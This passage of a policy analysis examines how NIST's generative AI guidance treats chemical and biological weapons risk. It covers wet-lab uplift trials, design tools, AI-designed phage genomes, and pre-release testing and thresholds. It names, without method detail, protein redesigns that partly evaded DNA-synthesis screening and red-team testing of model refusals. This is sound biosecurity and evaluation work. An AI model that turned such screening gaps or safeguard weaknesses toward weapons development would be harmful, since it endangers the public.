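The trial also gives a rough check on whether gains multiply across tasks. If models made success 1.42 times as likely at each of the three core tasks, and the gains multiplied, completing the sequence would be about 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated only 1.32 times, perhaps partly because the models helped little with assembling DNA. But the interval for their estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so the gains may have multiplied to some extent.

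The results are stronger evidence against a very large benefit. In the trial of computer tasks, novices with models were more than three times as accurate as those without them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, so that success rate could not have tripled.

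These findings concern only the "expertise" in NIST's statement, because the researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory. Participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or work in secret. The trial did not cover chemical weapons.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Completion rates were low, but the details suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on clean technique and judging cells by eye, but it was much easier than they expected, even without models. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, which requires a good deal of computer analysis before any bench work, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials.

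*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people with LLM access, 60 requested materials for this task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several DNA pieces, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

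Twelve successes out of 56 would mean that about 21 percent of people with the right materials could do the bench work. Counting only the 29 who chose correctly raises the figure to 41 percent, which makes lack of laboratory skill look like a smaller obstacle and wrong advice a larger one. The higher figure may overstate the ability of novices in general, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with the right plan.

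If their reading is correct, part of the barrier in 2025 was a weakness in the models that developers can fix. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

### What newer models change

Most of the trial used models released before July 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants on August 7, about two weeks before the end. The estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to these models and the people who used them that summer. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

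More accurate models would probably help novices more, especially with planning before bench work. How much more is hard to predict, because even with correct advice, novices may still fail because they run out of time, have clumsy technique or cannot describe a problem. In the 2025 trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully.

Tests of 2026 models without human participants give mixed evidence. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI systems the records from 20 real points in drug discovery and genomics projects and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met only about 41 percent of the grading criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The systems interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

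An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a beginner probably could not. These decisions are also much harder than routine laboratory work, and each system tried each task only once. The results therefore suggest that AI cannot yet replace expert judgment, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can teach basic skills. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test closer to routine work, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, but it also measures the model alone.

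### Coaching and automated laboratories

AI could weaken the barrier of practical skill by teaching people to do the work or by directing machines that do it for them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the first possibility. It states that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and help solve laboratory problems in real time through video and audio. Showing a model a failed experiment is easier for a beginner than describing it in technical terms. Yet in Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, and uploading more images did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The benefit of a model's coaching therefore also depends on how well people use it.

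The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised the second possibility in its comments on the April draft. It argued that barriers of skill and resources were probably falling because machines could do a growing share of laboratory work and because researchers could rent some of those machines remotely.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on producing a protein without living cells, robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out, and the results went back to the model. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

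People still prepared and loaded the materials, and *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they also chose the goal and set the limits of the experiments. The largest improvement came when the model gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but the team improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to GPT-5 alone. The project also involved mixing liquids in small plates, which suits robots well, so it does not show that they can handle the less predictable work of growing living things.

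Robotic laboratories have nevertheless become easier to hire. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, Ginkgo launched a service in March 2026 that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for having robots perform it. But in a survey of 300 industry leaders that spring, only 1 percent saw AI delivering value in the laboratory, compared with 54 percent for regulatory documents. The survey covers legitimate companies, which have more money and expertise than most attackers, so their limited success suggests that such automation is not yet easy to use.

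A customer of a remote laboratory needs neither hands-on skill nor their own laboratory, which would weaken both parts of NIST's statement. But the company that owns the robots can see what the customer wants to make and refuse the order. An attacker would therefore gain skill and equipment but lose secrecy if the company checks its customers and their orders.

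## Chemical and biological design tools

NIST's last warning in the CBRN section is about specialized software that could help people design new substances and organisms. A chatbot, by contrast, can mostly help with ones that scientists have already described.

### How a design tool differs from a chatbot

A design tool usually produces a sequence, a structure or a score, whereas a chatbot answers in text. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Its training data included about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment and placed in a public database, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

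Suppose a company wants a laundry enzyme that survives hotter water. A chatbot could explain why heat damages enzymes and suggest papers to read. A design tool could generate a hundred altered versions of the enzyme and rank them by predicted stability. The company would still need someone to choose a suitable tool, run it, spot implausible results and test the best candidates in a laboratory.

Biologists often describe this work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The National Academies committee found that AI helps researchers most when they are generating ideas and designs. It can also help them analyze results before the next round, but it does not replace the experiments.

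Design tools and related software are now common. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on protein sequences to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and evade immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Such predictions help vaccine designers, but they could also interest someone who wanted to make a virus more dangerous.

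### Who can cause harm, and how much

NIST takes its distinction between chatbots and design tools from Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which both versions of the Profile link to. Sandbrink, of the University of Oxford, introduced the term "biological design tools" for systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. NIST later extended the term to cover chemistry, which is why its abbreviation, BDTs, has no letter for "chemical".

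Sandbrink argued that language models mainly affect how many people can cause harm, while design tools mainly affect how much harm the most capable people can cause. His paper sets out the four combinations, assuming that nobody adds safeguards.

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Few people can cause large-scale harm | More people can use existing capabilities |
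| With design tools | The worst possible harm increases | The worst possible harm increases, and more people can cause it |

The last combination is the most worrying because the two effects multiply. If language models made ten times as many people capable of an attack, and design tools made the worst attack ten times as harmful, the expected harm could rise a hundredfold. This assumes that all the newly capable people could also use the design tools, which is doubtful if the tools remain hard to use.

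Sandbrink gave two main reasons why design tools could increase the worst possible harm. Some scientists have hypothesized that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly, and a good enough design tool might let someone escape it. Design tools might also make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and could harm friendly troops. A more predictable weapon might not have had those drawbacks.

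He described these risks as still largely speculative. The design tools of 2023 could create only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. He thought terrorism with a specially designed pathogen was unlikely because few people would want to attempt it and it would take great skill.

Sandbrink also expected the distinction to weaken. Design tools could help less skilled people if the tools' designs worked without repeated laboratory testing. Language models could let people run design tools in plain English, and language models trained further on biological data might become the best design tools.

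### The drug discovery experiment

In the best-known early demonstration, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI tool for finding medicines could also propose new toxic chemicals ("Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", 2022). Sandbrink describes the results as blueprints for plausible chemical weapons.

The researchers computed these candidates but did not make any. A molecule predicted to be dangerous may be unstable, impractical to produce or much less toxic than predicted. The experiment also had no comparison group of chemists working without AI, so it did not measure uplift. It did show that a tool built for medicine can be turned to a harmful purpose, whether or not any particular molecule would have worked.

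NIST linked to this paper in the CBRN section of the April draft. In the final version, NIST removed the link but kept the paper in the reference list, so the CBRN section discusses chemical design without linking to any study of it.

### How NIST softened the warning

In April, NIST wrote that an AI system might be able to work out how to create new biological hazards or chemical weapons, "posing risks to society or national security". In July, NIST wrote instead that as design tools improve, "it will be important to assess their potential to be used for harm". It gave the design of new harmful agents as an example and added a reference to beneficial uses.

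The final wording is more accurate in some respects. The April draft described chemical and biological tools as "trained on biological data", which left out chemical data, and NIST corrected this to "scientific data". The mention of beneficial uses is also fair, since developers generally intend these tools for medicine and research.

NIST replaced a statement about a danger with advice to study it, but did not say who should do so. The company or university that builds a tool is the obvious candidate, but it may have no weapons specialist.

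NIST also removed the April draft's useful explanation that design tools were a particular concern because information about new agents was "not likely to be publicly available". Because this information is unlikely to be public, a search engine is also a poor baseline for measuring a design tool's uplift. A fairer test would compare people using the tool with equally skilled people using older design methods. None of the studies behind the finding of "minimal assistance" made this comparison.

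### A gap in the Profile's scope

The Profile's first footnote quotes a broad definition of generative AI that covers images, video, audio, text and "other digital content", which could include protein sequences. The footnote then narrows the term for this document, where it "generally refers to generative foundation models". Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

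Many design tools do not fit that description. NIST calls them "highly specialized", and some make predictions about existing molecules without generating anything. The April draft was even narrower because its footnote referred to "dual-use foundation models", which under President Biden's order have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

The boundary is blurry because some developers now train foundation models on proteins or genomes, and the word "generally" allows for exceptions. NIST also discusses design tools in the CBRN section, so it evidently did not mean to exclude them.

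None of the suggested actions that NIST tags for CBRN mentions design tools. Some are general enough to apply anyway, such as GV-1.2-002, which calls for policies to evaluate "risk-relevant capabilities" before and after release. Others fit chatbots much better. For example, MS-2.6-006 suggests checking that systems properly handle queries that could lead to weapons creation. A chatbot can often recognize such a query from its wording, but the input to a design tool may be only a structure or a numerical target that doesn't reveal what the user wants.

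NIST also suggests in GV-4.2-003 that organizations document the effects of third-party plugins, add-ons that connect a model to other software. The action could cover a chatbot connected to a design tool. But NIST tagged it only for supply-chain risks, so a company searching the Profile for CBRN actions would not find it.

### NIST asks for help

On October 4, 2024, ten weeks after the Profile came out, NIST's AI Safety Institute asked the public how to make these tools safer. Its request, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), covered any AI model that can help analyze, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Unlike the Profile's footnote, this definition includes small specialized models and models that only predict. Its examples range from protein design tools to automated laboratory platforms.

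NIST grouped its questions under five headings:

- how to assess a model's capabilities and risks
- how to reduce the risk of misuse
- what happens when such models work with each other or with other AI systems
- how they affect existing biological defenses
- what research and cooperation the future would require

The Profile had advised readers to assess design tools, but how to do this was still largely unsettled. NIST was now asking what evaluation methods existed, whether one method could work for different types of model, and how to evaluate a tool that has a legitimate purpose but may produce harmful designs. It also asked for research on language models that use specialized tools, a combination the Profile mentions only briefly, when it refers to AI systems' access to "relevant data and tools".

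Comments were due on December 3. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, replied that specialized tests of chemistry and biology knowledge already existed, but that researchers had written them for chatbots. A design tool that produces only protein sequences cannot answer a multiple-choice question. CSET also warned that people easily treat success at one evaluation task as proof of a broader ability. For instance, a tool's success at designing a protein that binds to a chosen target does not prove that it can design a working toxin.

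The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a group of researchers and companies in the field, sent its own reply, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The following March, it commented on a separate NIST draft about the misuse of foundation models. Its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) supported the draft but recommended that the institute better characterize the risks specific to design tools and develop safeguards that would not hold back innovation.

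### The National Academies' assessment

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a report on AI in the life sciences in March 2025. The committee tried to isolate what AI adds to biological risk, which it called ΔAI, and examined three possible harmful uses.

| Use | What AI tools could do in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Designing simple molecules such as toxins | Design new versions and redesign existing ones |
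| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Model some specific features, with poor data and many complications |
| Designing a virus from scratch | Nothing available could do this |

The committee judged that the toxins existing tools could design would probably threaten people only locally, because toxins do not spread from person to person. A new virus could cause a pandemic, but the committee knew of no tool that could design one and no dataset suitable for training such a tool. Sandbrink had never claimed that the worst-case harm he was concerned about was already possible, and it remained mostly a concern about the future.

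The committee also saw large benefits. AI tools could improve disease surveillance and speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies, including during a deliberately caused outbreak.

The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy to the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute, in which the government would watch for particular datasets and capabilities and assess the risk when one appeared. For example, if scientists collected data that clearly linked viral sequences to the severity of disease, the government would test whether AI models could use the data to predict or design more harmful viruses. The committee argued that data provide an early warning because a model cannot learn a biological skill without suitable examples.

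This is more useful than NIST's advice to assess potential harm because it specifies when an agency should act and what it should look for. Its weakness is that it depends on monitoring, which could miss a private company that collects the data without telling anyone, or a general model that acquires the skill in a way the committee did not anticipate.

### Viruses designed by AI

One of the committee's examples of a warning sign was an AI model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to reproduce. Six months after the report, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working viruses. *Science* later published the paper, "Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models", by King, Driscoll and colleagues.

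The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria, not people. The researchers used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They guided the models with ΦX174, a natural phage first sequenced in 1977. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the models generated roughly 300 candidate genomes, 16 of which produced viable viruses.

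These results are much stronger evidence of capability than the chemicals computed in 2022, because the researchers built and tested the designs. King and colleagues also used electron microscopy to confirm that one of the phages had incorporated a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the usual one. The models had apparently produced a working combination without simply copying their template.

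This may disprove the committee's conclusion, depending on what "from scratch" means. The models wrote whole genomes, but with a well-studied natural virus as a guide. About 95 percent of the designs failed, so "predictably" does not fit very well either. The researchers also excluded viruses that cause disease from the training data, so the work does not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. It does make it harder to argue that AI cannot design a whole viral genome.

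The developers hope to use such phages against bacteria that no longer respond to other treatments. CAS, a scientific information service, reports that in laboratory tests a mixture of the AI-designed phages killed strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not.

CAS adds that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test grows much faster than the computation needed to generate them. In the phage experiment, about one design in 19 worked. If only one in 10,000 worked for a longer genome, researchers would have to build about 160,000 designs to get 16 viable viruses. A better model could reduce that number, but until one exists, the difficulty of laboratory work limits what people can do with these designs.

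### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies often compare each order with the sequences of known hazards. In 2023, Sandbrink warned that design tools could weaken this check by generating harmful proteins whose sequences do not resemble those of known hazards. He noted that nobody knew how often a protein redesigned in this way would keep its original function.

Researchers led by Microsoft tested the first part of this warning in 2025. They used AI to redesign hazardous proteins and checked whether screening software would recognize the results. The software missed some of them. After its developers improved it, it caught most, but not all, of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The study demonstrated a weakness in the software, but the researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so they could only predict that the proteins would be dangerous.

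The National Academies had reached a similar view earlier that year, concluding that AI tools could design simple molecules that "may evade" screening. The committee thought that AI could also improve screening, but that this would need more research. For example, a screening program that predicts what a protein does would not have to rely on the protein's resemblance to a known hazard.

### Language models that operate design tools

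Sandbrink's distinction depends partly on design tools being hard to use. If a chatbot can choose a tool, run it and interpret the output, a user needs less skill, and the two kinds of risk become less distinct. Researchers tested this directly in 2026.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well language models work with protein design tools. Its findings suggest that leading models can lower the barriers to protein design by finding information, identifying suitable tools and using them directly. A student working on a new medicine faces the same barriers, and helping such people is the main benefit of making these tools easier to use.

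*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use software to carry out a series of steps. The three tasks were to write code for laboratory robots, design DNA fragments and solve a problem related to DNA-order screening. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. The agents were strongest where they could draw on published knowledge and weakest on the task that required original reasoning about biological data. This suggests that in mid-2026 they were better at routine technical work than at original work, such as the new designs that most worried Sandbrink and NIST.

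*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) comes closest to measuring what design tools add to language models. It scored the biosecurity risk of genetic changes that language models proposed, first on their own and then with design tools they could use over several rounds. The combined score rose from 0.359 to 0.475, an increase of about a third, though two models did very slightly worse with the tools. The tools helped much less when they did not measure the property the model was trying to improve, but most models still gained something.

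The models that scored lowest on their own tended to gain the most, which *DRYLAB-Bench* attributes to a limit set by the tools. This fits Sandbrink's account well, since it suggests that language models make a capability easier to use while the design tools determine how far it extends. But the test concerns designs on a computer, and a higher risk score does not mean that a third more of them would work in a laboratory or that an attack is a third more likely.

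The systems can operate the tools, but none of the three tests measured how much this helps a novice produce a working design, and nobody else appears to have shown it. NIST's October 2024 question about language models that use specialized tools therefore has only a partial answer.

### Rules that apply after the design

Recent US policy mostly focuses on what people do with designs rather than on the design tools themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy that restricts high-risk biological research, including attempts to create dangerous agents first designed on a computer. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even on software that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern, such as a country the government considers a threat.

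The other policy, from November 5, 2026, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both customers and orders. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools. NIST must write the standards for screening and the methods for testing it.

There is a good case for this approach, because a biological design cannot hurt anyone until someone makes it. The Congressional Research Service also notes that many AI-generated designs may not work. Restricting the tools would burden the many scientists who use them for medicine. Sandbrink considered DNA screening a particularly effective safeguard against both kinds of AI.

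But the approach relies heavily on the screening that design tools may help people evade, and the new rule does not cover buyers without federal funding. It also does little about chemical weapons, which do not require synthetic DNA.

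## Suggested actions on testing, thresholds and release

NIST suggests 212 actions for managing the twelve risks and marks 31 of them as relevant to CBRN. Most of the 31 concern decisions a developer makes before releasing a model, such as what to test, whom to involve and how much risk to accept. NIST identifies the right decisions but gives little guidance on how to make them.

### How NIST numbers and tags the actions

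Every action has a code, such as GV-1.3-003. The letters stand for one of the AI RMF's four functions: GV for Govern, MP for Map, MS for Measure and MG for Manage. The middle number identifies a subcategory of that function, and the last number is the action's place within the subcategory. GV-1.3-003 is the third action under Govern 1.3, which is about how much risk management an organization needs.

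Beside each action, NIST lists the risks it addresses. These tags let a reader pick out the actions for one risk.

| Function | Actions tagged for CBRN | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 13 | 58 |
| Map | 4 | 39 |
| Measure | 9 | 72 |
| Manage | 5 | 43 |
| Total | 31 | 212 |

The CBRN tag appears on 22 percent of the Govern actions but only 12.5 percent of the Measure actions, so the advice leans toward writing policies. It is also fairly general, since every action with the CBRN tag has at least one other tag and only seven of the 31 mention CBRN in their text.

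NIST tagged GV-1.3-007 and GV-4.1-002 "CBRN Information and Capability" instead of "CBRN Information or Capabilities", the name it used in the other tags. A search for the category's exact name will miss both, and GV-1.3-007 is the plan to halt a dangerous system.

Under each group of actions, NIST lists "AI Actor Tasks", or kinds of work such as "AI Design" and "Governance and Oversight". It says that some actions apply only to developers and others only to organizations that deploy a model. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot write a test plan before the model exists.

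### The sequence of decisions

The table lists the main actions on testing and release in the order a developer might take them, along with the document each action calls for.

| Action | What the developer does | Kind of work | Written product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2-005 | Models possible threats | AI design | None named |
| GV-1.3-003 | Plans tests before developing highly capable models | Governance and oversight | Test plan and response policy |
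| GV-1.2-002 | Evaluates capabilities and safeguards before and after release | Governance and oversight | Policies |
| GV-3.2-001 | Arranges independent evaluations | AI design | Policies |
| MS-1.3-002 | Consults people with relevant expertise | Eight kinds, including domain experts | None named |
| GV-2.1-004 | Involves national security professionals | Governance and oversight | None named |
| GV-1.3-002 | Sets thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision | Governance and oversight | Thresholds and approval procedures |
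| GV-1.3-007 | Prepares to halt development or deployment | Governance and oversight | Plan |
| GV-2.1-005 | Protects whistleblowers | Governance and oversight | None named |

A developer that followed all nine actions would have a set of plans and policies, but the actions don't include recording the test results or the reasons for its decision. NIST suggests such records elsewhere. Under MS-2.3-003, testers share their results with the people who can approve a release. Under MS-4.2-005, the developer documents how public feedback exercises, including red-teaming, affected the go or no-go decision. Under MG-1.3-001, it documents the trade-offs in a release and considers releasing the model in stages. None of these three actions has the CBRN tag, so a developer that relied on the tags would miss them.

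The risk tags on the suggested actions are a poor guide to what a developer should do about CBRN, although the AI RMF calls in general terms for organizations to document risks and NIST encourages readers to use the whole framework.

### Planning the tests

NIST's action GV-3.2-005 suggests that organizations "engage in threat modeling" but does not explain what that involves or how it should shape testing. Threat modeling means working out who might misuse a system, what they would try to do and which steps the system could help with. The answers determine which tests are useful. For example, a company that builds a chemistry assistant might decide that trained chemists are a bigger concern than beginners. It should then test how much the assistant helps chemists, because a trial with beginners could miss the danger.

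Under GV-1.3-003, the most specific of the CBRN actions, a developer prepares a test plan and a response policy before it develops a highly capable model. A company that has already spent a great deal on a model has a strong incentive to choose a test the model will pass or to explain away a bad result, and writing the plan first makes both harder. NIST does not define "highly capable", so each developer decides when the advice applies.

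According to NIST, these tests are meant to evaluate "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities". This wording is odd because NIST classifies CBRN as a risk of misuse by humans, while the phrase literally describes an AI system that pursues a weapon by itself. NIST probably meant that a person might misuse the model, since the CBRN section discusses only malicious people. But a developer who read the phrase literally would test how the model behaves when it acts alone, and might not compare what people can do with and without it.

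GV-1.2-002 covers both the model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards, but NIST does not explain that these need separate tests. Refusals can conceal what a model knows, so a developer should first test a version that does not refuse, and then check how easily testers can get past the refusals in the version it plans to release.

The only testing tool that NIST names for CBRN is its own Dioptra, in action MS-2.3-004. Dioptra is free software for running repeatable experiments on AI models, and researchers use it mainly to test how well models withstand attacks meant to make them fail. NIST tagged MS-2.3-004 for seven of the twelve risks. A developer could use Dioptra to organize automated tests, including tests of chemistry or biology knowledge, but would have to supply the questions. The software also can't measure uplift without a trial that involves people.

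In an appendix, NIST warns that existing pre-release tests may be inadequate or may not match the way people use a system. Passing an exam written for humans does not establish that a model is reliable in the same field, and attempts to get past a model's safeguards may not be systematic enough to show this either. These are good reasons to distrust a single reassuring result, but NIST does not set a CBRN rule based on them.

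### Choosing the testers

Under GV-3.2-001, the amount of independent evaluation should be proportional to the risk. NIST doesn't say what makes an evaluator independent, so a contractor who is paid by the developer and hopes for more work might qualify. The clearest rule, in MS-1.3-003, is that people who run feedback exercises should not be directly involved in developing the same model. That action does not have the CBRN tag either.

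Independence is also of limited use without access. IAPS (2024), an AI policy think tank, urged NIST that February to ensure that outside evaluators have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. An outside biologist who can only use a chatbot's public version for a week will learn much less than an employee who can turn off its refusals.

NIST wrote MS-1.3-002 to cover several risks, so it suits CBRN only in part. It suggests evaluations with people who have relevant expertise "and/or" who represent the populations associated with a system's use. Representative users are essential when testing a hiring tool for bias, but a developer would learn little from running a weapons test on a representative sample of ordinary users, since nearly all of them have harmless aims. The developer needs specialists who can judge the answers and participants whose skills resemble those of a plausible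 attacker.

In GV-2.1-004, NIST recommends involving national security professionals, who can supply knowledge that most biologists and chemists lack about who is trying to obtain CBRN weapons and what has stopped them. The action covers mapping, measuring and managing the risk, so these professionals should ideally help from the threat model onward. A small developer may not know whom to ask if, unlike Anthropic, it has no government partner.

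### Thresholds and halting

GV-1.3-002 covers the decision to release a model. NIST suggests "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and says they should reflect measurements of a system's capabilities and risks. A minimum works well for accuracy and for safeguards, which might have to block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests. But for uplift a developer needs a maximum, and NIST never mentions one.

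NIST does not give a number for any of these thresholds. It does not tell developers which baseline to use, what kind of test to run, how many people to include or how to treat an uncertain result. IAPS had asked NIST to recommend that developers set thresholds at which a dangerous capability, including a CBRN capability, triggers their incident response plans. In GV-1.3-003, NIST suggests a response policy without saying what should trigger it.

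Under GV-1.3-007, a developer that finds that a system poses "unacceptable negative risk" can carry out its plan to halt development or deployment. GV-1.3-006 comes closest to defining that phrase. NIST gives three examples: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "large-scale risks could occur". The first two conditions would be met too late to prevent a CBRN attack. The third is so broad that it could cover any model with some knowledge of biology, and a developer that applied it literally might never release anything.

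Another action, MG-2.4-004, calls for specific criteria for deactivating a system and regular reviews of those criteria. NIST tagged it only for information security.

### A result the Profile does not settle

Suppose a developer follows this advice and runs a trial before releasing a model. It has decided not to release the model without stronger safeguards if the model doubles people's chance of succeeding at a certain laboratory task. In the trial, people with the model are 1.6 times as likely to succeed as people with only the internet, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.8. These numbers are invented, but the interval is about as wide as the one in Active Site's real laboratory trial.

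The developer could reasonably use any of these rules.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards if the model has a statistically significant effect | The interval includes 1, which means no effect | Release |
| Add safeguards if the best estimate is above 2 | The best estimate is 1.6 | Release |
| Add safeguards unless the whole interval is below 2 | The interval reaches 2.8 | Add safeguards |
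| Add safeguards if the chance of a ratio above 2 is more than 10 percent | The chance is about 22 percent | Add safeguards |

The 22 percent comes from the width of the interval and assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the model. All four rules are consistent with GV-1.3-002, but the first is the worst for this purpose. A small enough trial will almost never find a significant effect, so a developer could pass by recruiting fewer people. Under the third rule, a small trial makes passing harder, which gives the developer a reason to run a better one.

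A more precise trial may be expensive. If the estimate stayed at 1.6, the developer would need about six and a half times as many participants to bring the top of the interval below 2. But the estimate could come out higher next time, so even if the true ratio is 1.6, a trial of that size would have only an even chance of getting such a result. An 80 percent chance would require about 13 times as many participants as the original trial, or nearly 2,000 if the original had 150.

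The ratio also does not show the baseline. The success rate could have risen from 5 to 8 percent or from 50 to 80 percent, and the ratio would be 1.6 either way. In a group of 1,000 people, the first increase would add 30 successes and the second 300. NIST does not say whether a threshold should apply to the ratio, the number of additional people who succeed or the best performers.

An employee who thought the developer had made the wrong choice might not be protected either. In GV-2.1-005, NIST suggests protecting people who report a violation of law, harm that has already occurred or a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. The employee needs only a reasonable belief, which is a fair standard, but a manager could argue that a result compatible with no effect does not substantiate a risk. Employees would then have the least protection when the evidence is uncertain,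 which is often when a warning would be most useful.

### The case for leaving the numbers out

There are good reasons for NIST's approach. NIST wrote a voluntary guide for organizations of every size and sector, and the AI RMF lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. A threshold for a company that trains the largest models would be irrelevant to a bank that uses one to summarize documents. A number chosen in July 2024 might also have been wrong, since NIST described the science of measuring AI as "generally immature". Companies might then have treated meeting it as proof of safety because it appeared in a government document.

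Others in government and industry took a similar view. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, published a *Monitoring Template* for AI risks that illustrates how a decision might work but deliberately avoids suggesting specific thresholds. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, later argued that methods for measuring misuse risk were still limited. In comments on a separate NIST draft, it suggested labeling practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

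This defense explains why NIST did not choose a number, but NIST could still have suggested that every developer, before testing begins, write down its own threshold, the baseline, and what it will do if the result is uncertain. That would have left the level of acceptable risk to the user and suited companies of any size. An outsider could also have checked whether the developer kept to its own rule.

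The defense is also weaker for CBRN than for most of the other risks, because nearly all of the harm from an attack would fall on people who have no say in how much risk the company tolerates.

### NIST's more detailed draft

NIST was already working on a more specific guide, NIST AI 800-1, on the deliberate misuse of large general-purpose models. It released the first draft in July 2024 and the second on January 15, 2025. NIST says the second draft took account of comments from more than 70 experts. That draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven objectives, from identifying risks to disclosing how a developer manages them. It also lists the records that would show whether a developer had followed each practice.

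Before training an AI model, a developer writes a threat model that describes who might misuse the AI, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the AI might help with each task, and the harm that could result. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse suggests three kinds of attacker outside government: an organized group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. The developer then estimates the AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond the tools potential attackers already have.

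The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting capability testing with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results.

Separate tests check the safeguards. Red-teamers should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and have a clear goal and a reason to succeed. If they work on a safer substitute for the real task, the substitute should be at least as easy. Otherwise, their failure might only show that the substitute was too hard.

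According to the appendix, an uplift study generally needs enough participants to "rule out concerning effect sizes". If a doubling of success is concerning, the invented trial has not ruled it out, because its interval reaches 2.8, and the developer has more to do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also advises developers to look closely at the best performers, since a few very successful people may pose a serious risk even if the average hardly changes. It recommends measuring participants' skills with a preliminary test instead of relying on their own descriptions.

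A developer that can't manage the risk adequately should decide whether to change or delay the release. It can add safeguards, give access to fewer people or take more time to improve its estimate. It should also consider leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk it estimates and the risk it is willing to accept. This margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. With a limit of 2, for example, a cautious developer might act at 1.5, so it would strengthen safeguards at the invented result of 1.6 even under a rule based on the best estimate.

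Small companies could save a good deal of money by using written questions to compare their own model with one that researchers have already tested in a laboratory trial. If the tested model is known to pose little risk and the new model does much worse, the new model is probably safe enough too. This method does not help the company with the most capable model, which has no stronger model to compare it with.

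The second draft still contains no numerical threshold for CBRN. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued that a release decision should not depend on comparing an estimate of risk with a risk threshold. They wanted NIST to allow for capability thresholds too. A risk threshold might be a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack, whereas a capability threshold might be that a novice can complete a certain task with the model's help. Researchers can test a capability threshold much more easily, but it is only a proxy for the risk.

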